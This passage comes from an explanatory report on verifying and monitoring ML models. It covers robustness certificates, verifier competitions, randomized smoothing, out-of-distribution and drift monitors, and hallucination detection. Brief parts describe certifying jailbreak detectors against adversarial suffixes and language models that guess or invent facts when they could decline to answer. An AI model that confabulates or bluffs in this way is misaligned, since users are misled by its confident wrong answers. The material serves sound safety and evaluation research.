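The range of y includes negative numbers, so this doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. But y can't reach the lower end of that range, because h2 is 1.3 only when x1 is 0.9, and h1 is 0.7 only when x1 is 1.1. Interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent, even though both depend on x1.

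A better method keeps track of that dependence. Both units stay positive for every allowed change, so h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2, and the output simplifies to y = 3·x2 − x1. Its lowest value is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1 and its highest is 3 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the answer is always "urgent". The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, even though there are infinitely many possible changes.

Verifiers often store such relations as a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by an independent amount between −1 and 1. Here y = 0.5 − 0.1·e1 + 0.3·e2, where e1 and e2 are the amounts. The verifier carries these coefficients from layer to layer. Albarghouthi traces this style of proof to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a small program correct one instruction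 at a time.

### When a unit can switch on or off

The calculation was easy because neither ReLU could switch on or off. Suppose the same network receives x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.5, and each input can move by 0.3. The original output is 0.7. The sum x1 + x2 stays between 0.1 and 1.3, so h2 stays on, but x1 − x2 ranges from −0.9 to 0.3. This means h1 is zero for some changes and positive for others, so no single formula describes y.

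Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit for y of 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.5. A relaxation gives a higher limit by replacing the bent ReLU function with straight lines that enclose it. Over this range, h1 never exceeds the line 0.25·(x1 − x2 + 0.9), which meets the true function at both ends. Replacing h1 with this line gives y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.45, so y is at least −0.2. This is closer but still not a proof, because the line allows values of h1 that the network can't produce.

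The remaining step is to split the problem in two:

- If x1 is at most x2, h1 is zero and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.1.
- If x1 is more than x2, h1 is on and y = 3·x2 − x1, which is at least 3 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1.

One of these cases must hold, and y is positive in both, so the answer is certain.

With 40 units that can switch, there are about a trillion combinations, but branch-and-bound avoids examining most of them. The verifier computes a relaxed bound for the whole problem and, if that bound is not positive, splits one unit and bounds each half. It discards any half with a positive bound, along with all the combinations in it. It keeps splitting the rest until nothing is left, it finds an actual input that changes the answer (a counterexample), or time runs out. How well this works depends largely on which units are split and how tight the bounds are. The verifier α,β-CROWN, for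 example, tightens the bound by adjusting the slopes of its straight lines with gradient ascent, and runs many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

### What current verifiers can settle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Tools gain 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for a wrong one.

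The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Task | Weights in the network | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
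| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, networks trained for certificates | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The problems on aircraft parts also resemble real engineering requirements. Some test whether the predicted lifetime stays within a tolerance when sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent, and seven tools solved all of these.

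Size alone doesn't make a network hard to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, which has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers. Those properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply changing quantities together, and straight lines give only loose bounds on such products. The transformer problems were also chosen to be difficult, as contributors had removed the images that a simple method could certify and those where an attack succeeded. The overall rate of 94 per cent therefore doesn't predict how many of a hospital's images a verifier could settle.

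A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But ACT had ten wrong results on other problems, and Ladner and colleagues caution that the transformer set may not expose unsound verifiers because it contains hardly any problems with known counterexamples. Even the winner had one wrong result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and settled 3,108 problems, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. For a safety case, the best remedy would be for each verifier to output its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. The organisers name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

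### Certificates from a vote on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no weights, only a model's answers. It builds a new classifier around the model and certifies that one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, cite a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues for the method, which works as follows for images:

1. Make some copies of the image and add an independent random number to every pixel of each copy. The numbers come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ.
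2. Have the model label the copies, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Make a larger, fresh set of noisy copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, compute a cautious lower limit p for the probability that a noisy copy gets the label.
5. If p is above 0.5, certify the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of the area under the bell curve lies to the left of the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from its centre. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. No change with a 2-norm (straight-line length) below 0.64 can alter the majority answer.

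The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and altering the image shifts the cloud without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change abruptly. The worst model consistent with p = 0.9 would have a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, with the centre on the "urgent" side. The worst change would move the image straight towards that boundary. A change of 0.3 moves it 0.6 standard deviations closer and lowers the vote for "urgent" from 90 to 75 per cent. A change of 0.64 lowers the vote to 50 per cent.

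The statistical part of this guarantee is p, which has to be estimated from a sample because nobody can count all possible noisy copies. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "urgent". With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is at least about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to 0.56. With 9,000 of 10,000, the radius is 0.61. At this confidence level, an average of up to one certificate in 1,000 may use a value of p that is too high, or up to 40 a year for the invented hospital with its 40,000 scans. If p is right, the radius holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model. However, it applies to the vote over all possible copies, which the deployed system has to estimate from a sample each time.

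The number of copies needed rises steeply with the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies certify a radius of only 1.23 at σ = 0.5, and 100,000 copies certify 1.91. If the X-ray model took a tenth of a second per image, 10,000 copies would take about 17 minutes, which is tolerable for a weekly audit but too slow for a queue of emergency patients.

Accuracy suffers too, because the model has to recognise the finding through the noise. The hospital's requirement lets each of a million pixels change by 0.003, which gives a total change with a 2-norm of up to 3. To certify that with p = 0.9, σ would have to be about 2.3, more than twice the full range from black to white. A model could remove much of this noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but a splinter 10 pixels wide would then hardly stand out. Smoothing suits changes that are small in total, so it is a poor fit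 for large images in which every pixel can change slightly.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

Developers can also change the network so that more of its answers are stable and a verifier can prove this more easily. In adversarial training, they run a gradient search on each training image and adjust the weights to give the correct label to the worst version found. If each search takes ten rounds, training takes roughly ten times as much computation. Most of the leading models on the attack benchmarks use some form of adversarial training. But it only corrects failures that the search finds. It also does not specifically train the network to have tight bounds, so a verifier may be unable to prove that a stable answer is stable.

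Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective. For each image, the program computes intervals as in the first example, takes the worst output they allow, and adjusts the weights to improve it. In the small network, interval arithmetic gave a lower limit of −0.1. If training reduced the factor in front of h1 from 2 to 1.8, the lower limit would become 1.3 − 1.8 × 0.7 = 0.04, and interval arithmetic alone would be enough for a proof. However, the weights that give tight intervals may not be the ones that fit the data best, so current methods combine the two goals. MTL-IBP, for instance, combines an adversarial loss with one based on intervals.

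Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, which they describe as the state of the art. For each network, they ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and network | Limit per pixel | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
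| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the certified network classifies 57 per cent of clean images correctly and provably keeps the right answer for 35 per cent. The best defended model in the earlier comparison gets 94 per cent right on clean images and 74 per cent under attack, so a developer who requires proof at that distance gives up more than a third of the clean accuracy. Compared with the best undefended model, at 99.5 per cent, the loss in clean accuracy is about 42 points at 8/255 and 16 at 2/255. Part of this gap probably comes from the other models' larger, more modern designs, so these differences overstate the accuracy lost to the training method alone.

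Proof times also limit progress. At 2/255, nobody can yet tell whether the standard network or the wide one is more robust. The standard network has the higher proven figure, but if all the undecided images turned out to be stable, it would reach 72.6 per cent and the wide one 74.6. At 8/255 hardly any images are undecided, so the low figure reflects the networks themselves.

Another approach is to build a Lipschitz limit into the network. If each layer can stretch a distance by at most a known factor, the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of those factors. Calculating a certificate then takes one division, as in the first X-ray example. This takes almost no computation, so the networks of Leino and colleagues, which use this approach, can do it for every new image.

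However, multiplying the factors gives a pessimistic limit. In the small example, measured by the largest change to any input, the first layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the second by at most 3, which gives a limit of 6. With an original output of 0.5, this limit guarantees the answer only for changes up to 0.5/6, or about 0.083, which is less than the required 0.1. The network's true limit is 4, which gives 0.125 and would be enough. Over dozens of layers, these overestimates can make the limit useless unless developers design and train the network to keep it small.

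### What a certificate leaves open

A certified accuracy of 66 per cent describes a set of test images. It predicts roughly how many similar images would get a certificate, but a new patient's scan has none until the system computes one. The invented hospital takes about 110 scans a day. If each proof took 1,000 seconds, one machine would need about 30 hours to process a day's scans. A faster method that leaves more cases undecided may be more useful there, since the system can pass scans without a certificate to a radiologist.

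In the accuracy figures above, an image counts as certified only if the model also labels it correctly. For a new scan, a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is right or that the chosen distance reflects the changes that matter.

Some researchers certify more realistic changes, but only over small ranges. One set of problems in the competition concerns a camera that moves within a room by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted 6. The property being checked lets each pixel vary separately between the darkest and brightest values it takes during the movement. A proof therefore covers every real camera position within the movement, but the 6 refutations may rely on images that no camera could take.

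The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the hospital runs a program that rounds its numbers. An output very close to zero can be positive on one machine and negative on another. For the 2026 competition, the organisers had to specify which software version would be used to check counterexamples and create a separate category for those that fail the check by at most 0.0001. A supplier can require the certified output to stay a small distance from the border, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding. The proof does not cover resizing or compressing the scan before it reaches the network, unless the supplier includes that step in the verified model.

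### Certificates for language models

Robustness is harder to prove for text, partly because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 475 billion versions that differ from it in exactly two places. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, check every text in the set, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. The paper also argues against Lipschitz limits for language models, because limiting how sharply a model's output can change also stops the model from picking out the one word that matters. For example, a model that processes medical reports must be able to change its output sharply in response to the word "no".

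One approach is to certify changes to the embedding, the list of numbers into which the model first converts each token. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a refined form of zonotopes to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and believe they are the first to verify a language model of this size from end to end. By their own calibration, the changes they allow are only 3 to 7 per cent as large as the step to the nearest other token, so the certificate covers no actual edit to the text. The bounds across several layers also rely on sampled estimates enlarged by a safety factor, so they are weaker than a strict proof. Verifying one sample on a version with 355 million weights took about 2,700 seconds.

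In the verification competition's language problems, a large language model converts each sentence into an embedding, and a very small network classifies the embedding, for example to recognise risky medical questions. The verifiers check only the small network. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof covers the variants inside the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A refutation may again concern a point that matches no sentence.

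Smoothing scales better because it needs only the model's answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that adding bell-curve noise to words makes no sense, so researchers randomly delete, mask or replace tokens instead. Chen and colleagues did this for safety detectors, which are language models that judge whether a request is harmful. They list how likely each noisy copy is to arise from the original prompt and from an altered one. For the worst case, they assume that the detector's correct votes, up to their total share under the original prompt, fall on the copies that lose the most probability. If enough correct votes remain, no alteration of that size can change the verdict.

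With random replacement of tokens, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt. These guarantees apply to large models and cover actual edits, but the radii are small compared with the 20-token suffixes that the same researchers used in their attacks. An attacker with 20 tokens can change what the request appears to mean, so no certificate should be possible for every suffix of that length.

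*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives certificates only for random changes that don't affect the meaning of a prompt, which suits typing errors better than attacks. It also corrects a systematic shift that such changes cause inside the model, so that more examples can be certified without retraining. The paper leaves long answers to future work.

*BEAVER* (2025) can determine whether each text that a language model could produce with a probability above a chosen tolerance is acceptable. This is feasible because probabilities add up to 1, so with a tolerance of one in a million, at most a million complete texts can exceed it. The method works best for short outputs. If a model chooses each of 200 tokens with 90 per cent probability, the whole text has a probability below one in a billion, so a harmful message could be spread over many wordings that each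 fall below the tolerance.

By 2026, researchers had certified that some yes-or-no judgements by large language models would stay the same if a few tokens changed. None of these methods certifies that a model will give equivalent free-text answers to every reasonable wording of a question, so a hospital that uses such a model to summarise reports still has to rely on tests and on safeguards during use.

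## Detecting hazardous situations during use

Testing and certification take place before anyone relies on a model. During use, a monitor has to raise an alarm when something is wrong with the current case. Something can be wrong in at least four ways, and a monitor built to detect one may miss the others.

### Four reasons for an alarm

A situation can be hazardous because the system has left its operating domain, the input is unlike the training data, the model is likely to give a wrong answer, or the system's next action is dangerous. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur alone, as four invented X-ray cases illustrate.

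| Reason for an alarm | A case where only this reason applies |
|---|---|
| Outside the operating domain | The supplier has approved the model for adults only. The patient is 17 but has an adult's build, the training data include many similar patients, and the label is correct. |
| Unlike the training data | An adult has a new type of heart implant that appears in no training image. The lungs are easy to see, and the label is correct. |
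| Model likely to be wrong | An adult has a faint shadow of a common kind. About half of the many similar training scans were urgent. A radiologist is already reading the scan, so the label changes nothing. |
| Next action dangerous | The lungs are healthy and the label "routine" is correct. The software is about to send the patient home, although her blood oxygen is dangerously low. |

A monitor that receives only the image can't detect the last case, because the danger lies in another measurement. In the first two cases, an alarm takes some of a radiologist's time and prevents no error. Such alarms can still be worth having, because a monitor can't check for errors directly and has to rely on signs that often accompany them.

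### Rules for conditions and outputs

The simplest monitor checks whether measurable conditions fall within the operating domain. Before the X-ray model runs, a program can read the patient's age, the make of scanner and the exposure from the file, and reject any scan outside the permitted ranges. A self-driving car can check its position and its rain sensor in the same way. Engineers can read such rules, test them, and find out later why an alarm went off. The rules fail when nobody foresaw a condition, when no sensor measures it, or when the record is wrong. If a clerk types 1962 instead of 2022 as the year of birth, the program treats a four-year-old as an adult.

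Rules can also check outputs against physical or logical limits. If a model measures the heart on an X-ray as wider than the chest, the measurement is wrong, however high the model's confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) applies the idea to video. One of its rules raises an alarm when a detected object, such as a car, disappears and reappears within moments, since real objects don't behave this way.

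These checks miss errors that look plausible. Both "urgent" and "routine" are always possible labels, so no limit can reveal a wrong one. Checks on actions can also fail because they usually depend on the system's own perception of its surroundings. A rule against driving through an obstacle does not help if the perception software has not detected the obstacle.

### Distance and density

Other monitors measure how far an input is from the training data. They usually compare features, the few hundred numbers that the network computes from an image just before the scores, because comparing pixels works badly for the reasons given earlier.

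Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. Suppose there are only two features and they vary independently. Among training scans labelled "routine", the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new scan with the values 12 and 8 is 1 standard deviation from the average on the first feature and 6 on the second, so its distance is √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1. A scan with the values 13.6 and 5 is about as far from the average in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.8. The monitor calculates the distance to each class and raises an alarm if the smallest is above a threshold. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution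 Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, instead measure the distance to one of the nearest training examples, which avoids any assumption about how the training examples are distributed.

Both methods depend on what information the features retain. The network learned to separate urgent from routine scans, so it may have discarded anything else, including the signs that a patient is a child. A child's clear lungs can then have almost the same features as an adult's, and the methods would miss the difference. They can also raise false alarms. A rare disease that the model handles correctly sets off an alarm each time if its scans have features far from those of other scans.

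A density model does not rely on the classifier's features. It learns to estimate how probable each image is under the training distribution, and the monitor raises an alarm for improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found a serious fault in this approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers are smoother images with less variation between pixels, and the models gave such images high probabilities regardless of their content. A nearly blank X-ray could therefore receive a high probability and raise no alarm.

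### Confidence and disagreement

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities. With two labels and a gap g between the scores, the higher-scoring label gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), so the gap of 0.8 in the first X-ray example gives 69 per cent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) proposed raising an alarm whenever the highest probability is low. This requires almost no extra computation, and other methods are still usually compared with it.

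Like the reject option described earlier, this alarm can miss inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that this weakness is built into many networks. A ReLU network consists of straight-line pieces, so an input that moves far enough outwards in one direction stays on a single piece, where the gap between the scores almost always keeps growing. A gap of 8 gives a probability of 99.97 per cent, even if no training example was nearby. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can move outwards, but a laboratory value typed with two extra zeros can lie far outside the training data.

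Disagreement between models can also signal a hazard, but measuring it takes more computation. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. The networks tend to agree where training examples are plentiful. Elsewhere, the data constrain them less, so their answers often differ. If three of five networks classify a scan as urgent and two classify it as routine, the hospital has a reason to review the scan.

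Five networks can also make the same mistake. If they were all trained on data in which the portable scanner was used mostly for urgent cases, they may all have learned to recognise the scanner rather than signs of urgency. Training them on different data would protect against this better than giving them different starting weights, but it is harder to find hospitals with truly separate data than to get more computing time.

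### Drift over many inputs

Some problems show up only across many cases. Suppose the X-ray model normally labels 4 per cent of scans urgent. The hospital takes about 770 scans a week, so it expects about 31 urgent labels, with a standard deviation of 5.4. A new scanner raises the share to 6 per cent, or about 46 a week. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal, at about 47, would go off in slightly under half of the weeks. The hospital would probably learn of the change within a few weeks, after the model had labelled a thousand or more scans from the new scanner.

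A drift monitor continually compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several ways of doing this and found that statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked well, and better than many tests on the raw images. The outputs are few and relate to the task, whereas a test on a million pixels has to detect a change among a lot of irrelevant variation.

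An alarm about drift doesn't show which scans the model got wrong, or whether it got any wrong. A flu epidemic can set off the alarm because more patients are ill and more scans are correctly labelled urgent. The monitor can also miss errors, which is more dangerous. If the new scanner causes ten false "urgent" labels a week and makes the model miss ten urgent scans, the total stays the same and there is no alarm. The hospital should therefore have radiologists read a small random sample of scans every week, whether or not there is an alarm, and compare their labels with the model's.

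### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors produce an alarm score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, called AUROC, is the probability that a random hazardous case gets a higher alarm score than a random harmless one, which is calculated in the same way as an agent's discrimination. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

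The other common score is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the monitor detects 95 per cent of hazards, so a high score means wasted work. Many papers reverse the definition. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, so a high score means missed hazards. Researchers call both figures "FPR95", so buyers should check which definition a paper uses.

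Neither score takes into account how rare hazards are. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 scans are hazardous, and a monitor has 95 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms:

- It detects 0.95 × 100 = 95 of the hazardous scans and misses 5.
- It also raises 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false alarms.
- The total is 5,090 alarms, of which 95, or 1.9 per cent, are real.

A radiologist would check about 54 alarms for each real hazard. After a few hundred false alarms, many people would start to dismiss alarms quickly, and the actual detection rate would fall below 95 per cent. If 10,000 of the scans were hazardous, 68 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A supplier who tests a monitor on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless scans will therefore see a far higher share of correct alarms than the hospital does.

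The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be real at the original hazard rate. A second monitor could help by checking only the 5,090 alarms. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 90 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 27 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, but monitors that use the same features would tend to make the same mistakes.

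### What benchmarks show for unfamiliar images

The monitor in that example is very good. If the alarm scores of hazardous and harmless scans follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99, a level that published detectors of out-of-distribution inputs reach only on easy tests.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a common benchmark that separates easy from hard cases. A network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet receives photographs of other things. "Far" images, such as close-ups of textures, look different from ImageNet's, while "near" images show classes that resemble ImageNet's own. The table shows rounded ImageNet results for a standard network, ResNet-50. The last row is the detector from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which rescales the features before calculating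 a confidence score.

| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest training examples | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Rescaled features (SCALE) | 0.81 | 0.97 |

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and newer detectors may do better. The difference between the columns matters more to a hospital than the exact values. A photograph of a foot in the chest X-ray queue is a far case, and most detectors would catch it. A child's chest or a disease missing from the training data is a near case. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.97 means about 16 per cent false alarms at 95 per cent detection, and 0.81 means about 66 per cent. Among the 100,000 scans, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would raise roughly 65,000 false alarms, so the hospital might as well have its radiologists read every scan.

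Errors in the test images have also distorted the results. *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some of the collections researchers used as unfamiliar images, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's own classes. Detectors therefore lost points for correctly treating those images as familiar. The paper introduces a replacement, NINCO, in which every image was checked by hand, and OpenOOD includes it among its near cases.

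### Why no detector can work in general

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether better methods and more data could eventually solve the problem. They assume, as is usual, that the learning method trains only on familiar examples and must then classify familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if, with enough training examples, the resulting classifier can perform arbitrarily close to the best one in the chosen family, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later. They prove that the task is not learnable in several general settings.

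In one of these settings, unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones. For example, suppose a detector uses only a scan's brightness, and the brightness of the training scans is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Hospital A later receives many unfamiliar scans, all between 0.9 and 1, so that most scans in this range are unfamiliar. Hospital B receives as many, all between 0 and 0.1. The best detector for A rejects the brightest scans and accepts the darkest, and the best one for B does the reverse. Both hospitals have the same training data, so a learning method gives them the same detector, which cannot be the best one for both. More training scans would not help, because they contain no information about which unfamiliar scans will arrive later.

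Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of classifiers has limited complexity. They also show that learning is possible under some conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the family includes practically every classifier.

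This rules out a guarantee that a detector will catch every kind of unfamiliar input, though a detector for a particular new scanner may still work. A supplier who claims that a monitor detects "any unfamiliar input" should have to name the kinds of input used in the test, just as a robustness requirement lists its modifiers.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) more directly criticises detectors that use the confidence or features of an ordinary classifier. Confidence measures how clearly an input fits one known class rather than another, but the detector is supposed to determine whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. If a classifier is trained on cats and dogs, an animal that could be either gets low confidence even though it is familiar, while an aeroplane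 may get high confidence if it has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Distances between features have the same problem, because the classifier learned features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its training did not require it to separate aeroplanes from either.

They argue that the mismatch remains even with larger models, more data, ensembles, combinations of confidence with features, or training with sample outliers. They also find that density models are limited in a different way.

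One possible reply is that users rarely care whether an input is unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) had argued before the criticism appeared, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input, as with the new heart implant, and wrong about a familiar one. On this view, low confidence about the ambiguous animal is a useful alarm but should not have been called out-of-distribution detection.

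This answers half of the criticism, because it justifies the alarm for the ambiguous animal. It doesn't address the more dangerous error, the confident mistake about the aeroplane, which raises no alarm under either description.

Defenders can also point to the benchmark, where detectors that supposedly measure the wrong thing identify far images very well. An indirect sign can be useful, as fever is for detecting infection, but how well it works depends on the inputs in the test. The drop in performance from far to near images fits the critics' explanation. A hospital can use such a detector as a simple filter for gross errors, along with explicit rules for the patients and equipment that the supplier has excluded.

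### Uncertainty in a language model's answers

A language model that invents a fact may write it as fluently as a true one. Its token probabilities give some warning, but they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, separate the two:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, ten in their main experiments, at a temperature that allows the answers to vary.
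2. Group answers that mean the same, using the rule that each must entail the other.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c, either from the token probabilities or simply from the share of answers in it.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ P(c) · log₂ P(c), and raise an alarm if it is high.

Suppose the hospital asks which lung has collapsed and gets ten answers. Six mean "the left", three mean "the right" and one means "neither". The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers mean "the left" in ten different wordings, they form one group and the entropy is zero. Entropy calculated from the wordings would be 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers, and would cause a false alarm.

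The researchers tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. By the base-rate calculation, 0.79 is too low for a hospital to act on every alarm when errors are rare. Semantic entropy is more useful when a model makes frequent errors, or for choosing which answers to check first.

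The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. If the model learned a false claim from its training data and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error. A question with several good answers, such as "name a cause of chest pain", has high entropy even though nothing is wrong. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) reduce this computation by training a simple classifier to estimate the entropy from the model's internal values during a single answer.

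### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered by any model, for example because they leave out necessary information or assume something false, and a good response says so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 20 datasets that mix unanswerable questions with ordinary ones. The unanswerable questions involve unknown facts, missing details, false premises, matters of opinion and outdated information. Some are mathematics or science problems from which the researchers removed a necessary fact.

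None of the 20 models handled the whole range reliably, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. A model trained to solve problems tends to fill in a missing number itself and carry on. Careful instructions in the prompt improved abstention but did not eliminate the problem.

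These models are several generations old, and other work from 2025 suggests that training can change the behaviour considerably. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 52 per cent. The older model would rank first on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

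*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult factual questions, using a scoring rule that removes the reward for blind guessing. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and a refusal counts as zero. Overall scores range from −100 to 100. When the benchmark appeared, only three models scored above zero, and the best had 4.8. Most leading models of late 2025 therefore gave more wrong answers than right ones on these questions, even though they could have declined to answer.

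There is some evidence of a usable signal inside the models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal patterns that distinguish names a model has learned about from names it hasn't. When they strengthened or weakened these patterns, the model refused questions about famous people or invented facts about unknown ones. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked for. For example, it may recognise a well-known drug and still have no basis for stating its dose in newborns.

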